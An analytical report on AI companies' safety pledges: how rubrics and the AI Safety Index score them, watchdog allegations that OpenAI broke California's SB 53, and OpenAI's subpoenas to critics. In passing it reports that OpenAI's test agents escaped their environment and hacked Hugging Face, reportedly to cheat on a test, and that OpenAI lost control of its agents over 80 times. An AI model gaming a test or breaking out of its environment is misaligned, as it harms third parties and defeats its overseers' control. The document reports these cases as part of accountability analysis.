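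Anthropic's point shows only that the company says it has a programme, not whether the programme works. Anthropic did not earn the point for restricting access to model weights, because its framework described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning weights. It could have earned that point by adding a phrase to the document, without changing its security.

The rubric also distorts the scores for one pledge. The companies promised to offer rewards for reports of weaknesses in their AI systems *or* to include those systems in an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as separate items, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did only one, scored 50% despite keeping their promise. The published average for this pledge is 34%. It would have been 50% if either alternative had been enough for full credit.

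### The results and the free points

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it joined only in July 2024, so it had about five months before the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen.

Companies could get some points without taking any action. Eight of the sixteen didn't make models that generate audio or images, and each got all four points for labelling such content. Apple, which does make such models, got none of those points and finished with four in total, the same number that each of the eight got by default.

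The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from how the rubric treats membership. Anthropic, for example, got two points for being a member, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Membership gives a company a place to share information but doesn't show that it has shared any. Still, the two items together are worth only 6.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap.

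### Which average is final

The overall average differs between published versions of the study. Wang and colleagues report 54% in the abstract of the final version, published in the conference proceedings on 15 October 2025, but 52% in the abstract on the conference's web page and in a listing for NeurIPS, another AI conference.

| Version | Overall average in the abstract | Overall average in the results | Model weights in the results |
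|---|---|---|---|
| Conference web page and NeurIPS listing | 52% | – | – |
| Revised preprint | 53% | 52.3% | 16.7% |
| Final paper | 54% | 53.3% | 22.9% |

The figure to cite is 53.3%, from the final paper's results. The 54% in its abstract doesn't match them.

The averages differ mainly because Wang and colleagues changed some scores. An average of 52.3% is 251 of the 480 possible points, and 53.3% is 256. Three of the five extra points went to Palantir automatically for model weights. The other two probably come from the item on sharing information with other companies, where the number of companies with a point rose from seven to nine.

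Palantir's score also accounts for the difference between the two averages for model weights. Sixteen companies could earn three points each, for a total of 48. The companies with evidence earned eight points, which gives the 17% in all the abstracts. Palantir's three automatic points raise the total to eleven, or 22.9%. The final paper includes those three points in this average but still lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. It also gives Palantir's overall score as 36.7%, although the full list of the company's points adds up to 46.7%.

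The 17% figure better reflects what companies had shown about protecting their weights, since Palantir's points rest on no evidence. The exemption was also applied inconsistently. Wang and colleagues scored Scale AI on Donovan, a platform it built for military and intelligence planning, but gave the company zero on the same three items because they found no relevant evidence.

### Scoring disclosure instead of conduct

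Under these rules, a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unguarded. Wang and colleagues respond that judging the companies on what they disclose is reasonable because they made the pledges publicly and have expressed support for transparency. That justifies the exercise, but the scores still measure disclosure.

A zero is also stronger evidence of inaction on some pledges than on others. A bug bounty works only if outside researchers know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that pledge probably have no bounty that covers their AI models. A zero for model weight security is weaker evidence, because a company may have good reasons not to discuss how it protects its weights.

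The rubric can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with the child protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. They were much stricter about a $2 million fund that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI. OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand the technology, because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact.

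Wang and colleagues relied on companies' documents but didn't simply accept their conclusions. Meta said it had met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required evidence that Meta had shared something beyond it. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty but didn't say whether it covered the company's AI systems, so it got no point.

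### The Brennan Center's letters

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to fill such gaps by asking the companies. On 18 December 2024 it wrote to the signatories of the White House commitments and of a February 2024 Munich accord on AI in elections. It listed the information it already had and asked each company what it had done about each pledge and for links to evidence. It requested replies by 16 January 2025 and later published the correspondence.

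Amazon (2025) replied on 28 January, twelve days late, when the Brennan Center was already finalising its report. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon zero on the use of outside experts to attack its models. Amazon wrote in its reply that it had worked with other companies to develop ways of testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for deception by models. But it didn't name these companies or describe what they had done, so the reply might not have earned the point either.

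On security, Amazon mainly described how it protects its customers' data. The pledge was about the company's own model weights, which it didn't mention.

Google went through the White House pledges one by one. Under the pledge on "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", it wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework with support from central security teams. It also described an AI security coalition it launched with other companies in July 2024. It didn't say whether it had an insider threat programme or who could access the model weights.

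The letters produced little new evidence on the pledge with the least public evidence to begin with. Much of Google's answer listed partnerships and launches it had already announced. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that had signed only the election accord, replied within hours by pointing to an update it had published in October.

But asking companies directly improves the evidence. If Google has published nothing about insider threats, a reader can't tell whether anyone there considered the question. When Google answers a direct question about the pledge and leaves out that part, the omission is more telling, though Google may have security reasons for it. The replies are also dated statements from named employees, which a later compiler can compare with what the company does. Companies can also point out documents the researchers missed, which Wang and colleagues' method doesn't allow.

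Combining the two methods would work better than using either alone. Researchers could score the public record, then send each company a list of the items on which it provisionally scored zero and ask for documents that would change those scores. They would separately mark any points based only on a company's reply, since a press officer's statement is weaker evidence than a published policy that outsiders can test.

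### How the AI Safety Index works

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, but a panel does the scoring. The July 2026 edition is the fourth, after those of late 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The institute describes the index as biannual, so the next edition is due around the end of 2026, and anyone citing these grades may want to check for it.

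The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026. They also sent companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, which are often internal documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey.

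Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, rather than marking them yes or no the way Wang and colleagues marked their items. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

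Expert reviewers can recognise that a test is badly designed or that a policy contradicts what a company does, whereas a yes-or-no rubric may give full credit for both. But readers could retrace AI Lab Watch's totals, and they can't do that with a panel's result. They also can't see whether the panel broadly agreed or one severe reviewer lowered a company's score.

That matters because several reviewers campaign on the issues they are grading. Sneha Revanur, for instance, runs Encode, the group that announced the August 2025 open letter to OpenAI. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing also concern the institute's own projects. One covers whether a company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised and which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence for now. A company could disclose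 a lot about its models and still lose credit on both.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published these overall results:

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
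| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The letters make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Seven reviewers grading six areas produce 42 grades per company. If all of them count equally, raising one grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, adds about 0.007 to the overall score. Three such changes would have kept OpenAI at the C+ it received in December, so its drop to C is poor evidence that its safety practices got worse. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is more than a full grade, which is far harder to explain by small changes in grading.

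All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than the four that didn't. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly, since it earns credit on one indicator and gives reviewers evidence on others. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, so answering could easily have put it ahead. xAI had answered the previous survey but skipped this one, so its lower grade alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from its conduct rather than from not answering.

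The institute also added two indicators on current harms for this edition, covering how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their models. These are reasonable subjects for a safety index, but a company's grade can now change because of something reviewers weren't asked to consider in December.

Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate".

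### Weakened pledges and the companies' replies

The finding most relevant to a dossier is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause. Reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its framework and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing.

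A compiler would have to split this finding into four entries because the companies didn't all make the same change. Anthropic replaced an unconditional pledge with its own discretion, while OpenAI added an exception for when a rival had already released a similar model. Russell goes further in the statement published with the index, where he says companies are now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised policies leave companies room to do that, but this doesn't mean they plan to.

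According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In Stein-Perlman's terms, these are conditional pledges that don't explain how the condition could be met. They would be almost impossible to break, so a dossier should record them separately from the companies' earlier pledges.

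Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and said more than half had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. Readers can check the increase in participation, but the claim about internal discussions is his own account of his organisation's influence.

Axios printed a reply from only one graded company, Mistral, which objected that the index penalises open models, because businesses that download its models can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The objection has some merit for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, since a company has little control over its weights once people have downloaded them. But it doesn't explain why, in July 2026,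 Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, when Meta, which has also released open models, had published one.

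## Allegations that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety framework with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, it made the same accusation about three later releases. Such an accusation is riskier for a company to ignore than a watchdog's bad grade, which has no legal consequences, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

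An accusation of lawbreaking has to meet a stricter standard than a tracker entry, which can label a pledge "unclear." The accuser has to show which document was the company's framework on the day in question and what it required, and a court has to decide whether the company complied. Only California's Attorney General can take OpenAI to court over SB 53. The Midas Project can publish its analysis and hope that journalists and officials take it up.

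### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to rate dangerous abilities. The rating means OpenAI thinks the model codes well enough to help someone cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

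According to the Midas Project, the framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating. They guard against misalignment, which here means misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had the rating, but OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

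OpenAI agreed about the rating, but wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

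OpenAI seems to have anticipated the objection. Model Republic reports that on page 29 of the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The newsletter contrasts this with the introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". Both passages could be true, since a company can attach several kinds of safeguards to one rating and activate only some. The acknowledgment makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding the problem, but it also shows that OpenAI knew the wording was a problem when it released the model and could have amended the framework first.

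### Testing the two readings

Whether OpenAI owed the safeguards depends on what the rule meant and what the model could do:

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project: a high cyber rating is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI: the model must also have long-range autonomy | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

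OpenAI should have had the safeguards in place if it is wrong about either the rule or the model.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as a policy. A model that loses track of its task after a few minutes can't do much to pursue aims of its own, however good it is at hacking, so OpenAI could reasonably have wanted both conditions when it wrote the framework. But the issue under SB 53 is whether the published framework already contained the autonomy condition. If it did, the system card merely explained it. Otherwise, OpenAI changed the rule in a system card, although SB 53 requires companies to publish a revised framework when they make material changes.

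Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, wrote on X that he had read the relevant documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. According to Model Republic, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. These sources aren't neutral, since all three people had criticised OpenAI before and Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project.

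OpenAI's own defence is better evidence for the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, and so conceded that this reading was at least possible. If the framework had plainly said that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could have quoted that sentence to settle the dispute.

The Midas Project also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That is fair criticism, since OpenAI wrote the rule and chose the release date, but writing an unclear rule isn't the same as breaking it. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but because it covers statements, it would not obviously excuse missing safeguards.

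The evidence on the model's autonomy is also incomplete. OpenAI relied on "proxy" tests, which measure something related to long-range autonomy, and on the judgement of its own experts, including a group that advises it on safety. It has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Topping a benchmark shows that a model was ahead of its rivals, but not that it had reached the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

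OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying the model lacked it. If a company may skip a safeguard whenever an imperfect test finds nothing, worse tests lead to fewer safeguards. Requiring companies to prove that a model lacks an ability would cause a different problem, because no company could do so. A well-written framework would specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

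The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording, but "OpenAI broke the law" is too strong for a dossier. It would be fair to write that OpenAI released a model with a high cyber rating without the misalignment safeguards that critics believe its framework required, and that it relied on an autonomy condition stated in the system card.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework explained how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and named SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest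 model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess each new model for all four dangers, assign it a tier from one to three for each, and take that tier's precautions.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Each of the three models should have received a tier for each of the four dangers, making twelve in total. Forlini reported on 14 September that the system cards didn't mention the tiers at all. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year.

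This accusation needs much less interpretation than the one in February, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. But a promise to assign tiers isn't necessarily a promise to publish them. OpenAI could have assigned all twelve privately, much as Google may have tested its updated Deep Think without publishing the results. SB 53 weakens this defence, because it requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assigned tiers for such risks, it should therefore have reported at least the outcome. If it assigned none, it didn't follow its framework.

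The argument is weakest for harmful manipulation. The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 include weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. OpenAI may have added manipulation to its document because of the European code. A court might have to decide whether a company breaks California's law by ignoring a section it wrote for another regulator.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it was complying with SB 53. It said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and that the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit particular regulations. On this view, the newer document describes OpenAI's existing practices and adds no separate assessment.

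That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. Readers who already know this would learn little from a cyber tier, so omitting the tier looks mostly like a paperwork failure.

It is a poor answer for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger. The February dispute shows that the older framework does address misaligned models, but through safeguards that depend on ratings for other abilities, so no existing rating can replace the missing tier. OpenAI also had recent evidence that the danger was real, because in July its experimental models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Neither of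 its statements to Fortune explains why it released Astra without the loss-of-control tier it had promised.

OpenAI may have added tiers since Forlini's report. It keeps a public change log for GPT-5.6 preview, so a compiler who repeats the allegation should check the current system cards and give the date of the check. Even if OpenAI has since published the tiers, readers would still need to know whether it did the assessments before releasing the models.

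### How Fortune handled the allegations

Fortune revised Nolan's February article on the day it appeared. According to the note at the end, the magazine moved up OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law and changed the headline to make clear the company disputed the allegation. It also clarified that OpenAI had written the passage in the system card to explain wording it considered ambiguous.

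None of these changes withdrew a fact or showed that the Midas Project was wrong. But the clarification matters, because a company looks better if it explains an unclear rule when it releases a model than if it discovers the ambiguity after a complaint. The new headline also fits the evidence, since the two sides disagreed about what the rule meant. Under the old one, readers who only see headlines would have learned of the accusation but not of OpenAI's denial.

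The article still opens with the claim that OpenAI "may have violated" the law, which Fortune attributes to the watchdog. This wording is safe because it is true of almost any unresolved accusation, but readers can't tell from it how strong the evidence is.

In September, Fortune put "may have violated" back in the headline, again attributing the claim to the watchdog. OpenAI's denial came in the seventh paragraph. The magazine had better grounds this time. Its reporters stated as fact that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its major releases since May, linked to the system cards, and left the legal conclusion to the Midas Project. Other journalists could do the same, since they can check for a missing tier themselves but can't decide whether a company broke the law.

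### What the Attorney General has done

In February the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Nine months later Bonta sued OpenAI, but over a different matter.

The lawsuit is about the July hack of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's models attacked the platform, reportedly while looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties, according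 to Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

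OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI tested experimental models, whereas the Midas Project had complained about what OpenAI did and published when it released finished ones. Filing the suit therefore doesn't mean Bonta has endorsed either of the watchdog's allegations. He hasn't publicly rejected them, and his office says it is monitoring whether AI companies comply with California's laws.

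Like a dossier entry, part of Bonta's complaint compares OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with its conduct in testing. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Unlike the Midas Project, Bonta can demand documents. That power can produce evidence such as the figure of more than 80 incidents, which an outsider could not have found by searching OpenAI's website.

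Bonta says OpenAI gave him little else. According to passages of the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If Bonta's description is accurate, the Midas Project could already read much of what he received.

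### Whether companies should write their own rules

Tyler Johnston told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt any safety plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the February dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release.

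Model Republic criticizes the result but accepts the lawmakers' reasons for this design: the companies understood their systems best, conventional regulation couldn't keep up, and a law had little chance of passing unless it worked with what the industry was already doing. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

Dean Ball's defence, which Model Republic summarises, goes further. He thinks AI changes too fast for legislators to write detailed standards, and also that technologists should lead. The February dispute partly supports him. OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy reliably, so any legal limit on it would have relied on a test that didn't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which critiques a separate OpenAI policy proposal, finds that there are still no established metrics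 for loss of control and no system of certified assessors.

But neither allegation against OpenAI depends on difficult science. One is about whether a rule had one condition or two, and the other is about whether OpenAI carried out a step in its own framework. Without setting any technical thresholds, legislators could require companies to state exactly what triggers each safeguard, say what they will do when a test is inconclusive, and publish every promised rating before release. Ball's argument is a good reason for leaving the thresholds to specialists, but not for letting companies write unclear rules.

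Model Republic argues that someone other than the companies should write the standards, and uses financial accounting as a model. In the United States, a nonprofit board of specialists writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. The newsletter also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would define the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

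However, accountants have had much longer to develop their methods and can usually agree on what they are counting, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test for loss of control. Private standard-setters might also compete for customers by being lenient, so the plan would depend heavily on the government body that licenses them.

Model Republic argues that independent auditors alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they would check each company against its own framework. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the thin framework it wrote for SB 53. OpenAI's framework had tiers that outsiders could look for, and when the Midas Project didn't find them, it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Companies may well conclude from the two cases that it is safer to promise less.

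The fines are too small to change that calculation. At $1 million per violation, the maximum would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases, and $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers. Model Republic puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so even $12 million would be about $16 for every $1 million of that value. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation are probably stronger deterrents.

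### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it wrote on LinkedIn that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI asked California for two main changes, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Companies would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation to catch serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The current law requires companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, but OpenAI wrote that reporting wasn't enough.

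These would be minimum standards set by law, which SB 53 mostly avoids, so OpenAI was asking California to move away from the approach Ball defends. The monitoring requirement would also cover one of the main failures Bonta alleges. Had such a rule been in force, he could have accused OpenAI of breaking a specific duty to monitor its models during tests, without arguing that its testing was a public nuisance.

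Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar point in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But start-ups would be exempt unless legislators also lowered the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

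OpenAI has a more immediate interest in a stricter law. It said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would put similar burdens on its large rivals. This interest doesn't make the proposal bad, and Kimura himself said the protections might be needed.

Monitoring models during training and improving cybersecurity would not have settled the disputes with the Midas Project, which were about an ambiguous clause and a missing risk tier. To settle such disputes, California would need to give someone the job of reading the frameworks and checking, before each release, that the company had done what it promised.

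Congress could also override SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Model Republic. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in November. If Congress followed the recommendation, safety frameworks in the United States would become voluntary again, and no Attorney General could use SB 53 to punish a company for breaking a pledge, such as by leaving out a risk tier it had promised.

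## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Six months before the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, OpenAI demanded to see the watchdog's files as part of a lawsuit to which the Midas Project was not a party. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued the company in federal court in August 2024 over its move towards a for-profit business. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that Musk was trying to harm it through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid", meaning his $97.4 billion offer for the company that February. According to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 12 August 2025 that these counterclaims could go ahead.

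The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to question outsiders. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments would have been evidence of the harassment OpenAI alleged.

A week after the ruling, on the evening of 19 August, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma to deliver legal documents. He worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, a local firm OpenAI had hired. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, was travelling in California and heard about the visit from his roommate, as Field (2025) recounts in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and one to the Midas Project. The open letter he had helped organise had been published 15 days earlier.

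Some later accounts are less reliable. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* dates the subpoena to October and, despite its title, describes no threat beyond the subpoena itself.

### What OpenAI demanded

OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, including when and how much each donor gave. It also asked for every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, including actual or possible changes to either, and for documents about possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Other requests concerned ties to Musk or Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* summarises the full text of the requests, which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published on X in October.

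Johnston wrote that complying would in practice have meant naming everyone he had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had demanded all his communications with such people. In Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI doesn't single out journalists or lawmakers, but the effect would have been much the same, because an email to a reporter about the restructuring would count as a document about a change to OpenAI's structure.

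Encode, which had announced the open letter, also received two subpoenas. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, dates them to early August. One was for the organisation and the other for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Kwon published the nine requests for documents:

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk or other named outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
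| 2 | Anything on coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Anything on donations, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | All funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure and changes to it | No |
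| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Anything on Musk's involvement in the open letter | Yes |
| 9 | Everything on the February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

Request 9 concerned an event at issue in the lawsuit, but Requests 5, 6 and 7 would have covered much that had nothing to do with Musk, including Encode's private discussions of a bill California's legislature was still debating.

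By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said they received subpoenas, according to Field. Besides the Midas Project and Encode, they were the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked its conversion to a for-profit company. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published the OpenAI Files, had not reported receiving a subpoena.

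### How a recipient can resist

A third-party subpoena orders someone outside a lawsuit to produce evidence or testify. In American federal courts, a party's lawyer can issue one without asking a judge, so a company can demand more than a court would enforce. Recipients can object in writing, and the company must then negotiate or ask a judge to compel an answer. They can also ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena (a "motion to quash"). They may argue that the requests are irrelevant or too burdensome, that the company could get the documents from its opponent, or that disclosure would violate the First Amendment's protection of private association.

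Meta objected on one of these grounds when OpenAI sought its documents about the February bid. OpenAI wanted them because Musk had asked Zuckerberg to help finance the bid, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reports that Meta told the judge OpenAI should get the material from Musk and his company xAI, and that Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had it. By 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had blocked further demands for evidence about the bid and Meta's role in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge found these demands "must wait".

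Calvin later wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct. Field quotes the court objecting to "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing (discovery is the collection of evidence before trial). But the objection concerned the evidence OpenAI wanted about Musk's bid and his past plans for the company. No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits.

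Small groups can use the same procedures as Meta, but they have much less money for lawyers. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching the records and fighting the subpoenas would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Kwon wrote that subpoenas don't "assign fault or carry penalties". Receiving one does neither, but a court can punish people who ignore a subpoena without a good excuse, so even a group with nothing to hand over may need a lawyer.

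### Kwon's explanation

Discussing the Midas Project, Kwon said that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed", ran campaigns backing his opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised "transparency questions" about where their money came from and whether they were working together. In September, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary similarly said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders. She wanted to know whether those backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

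Kwon also made an argument specific to Encode, which had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his case. Such a brief lets someone outside a lawsuit advise the court on a legal question. Kwon wrote that a third party that "inserts themselves into active litigation" should expect a subpoena. He found it odd that an AI safety group would side with Musk, and said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding.

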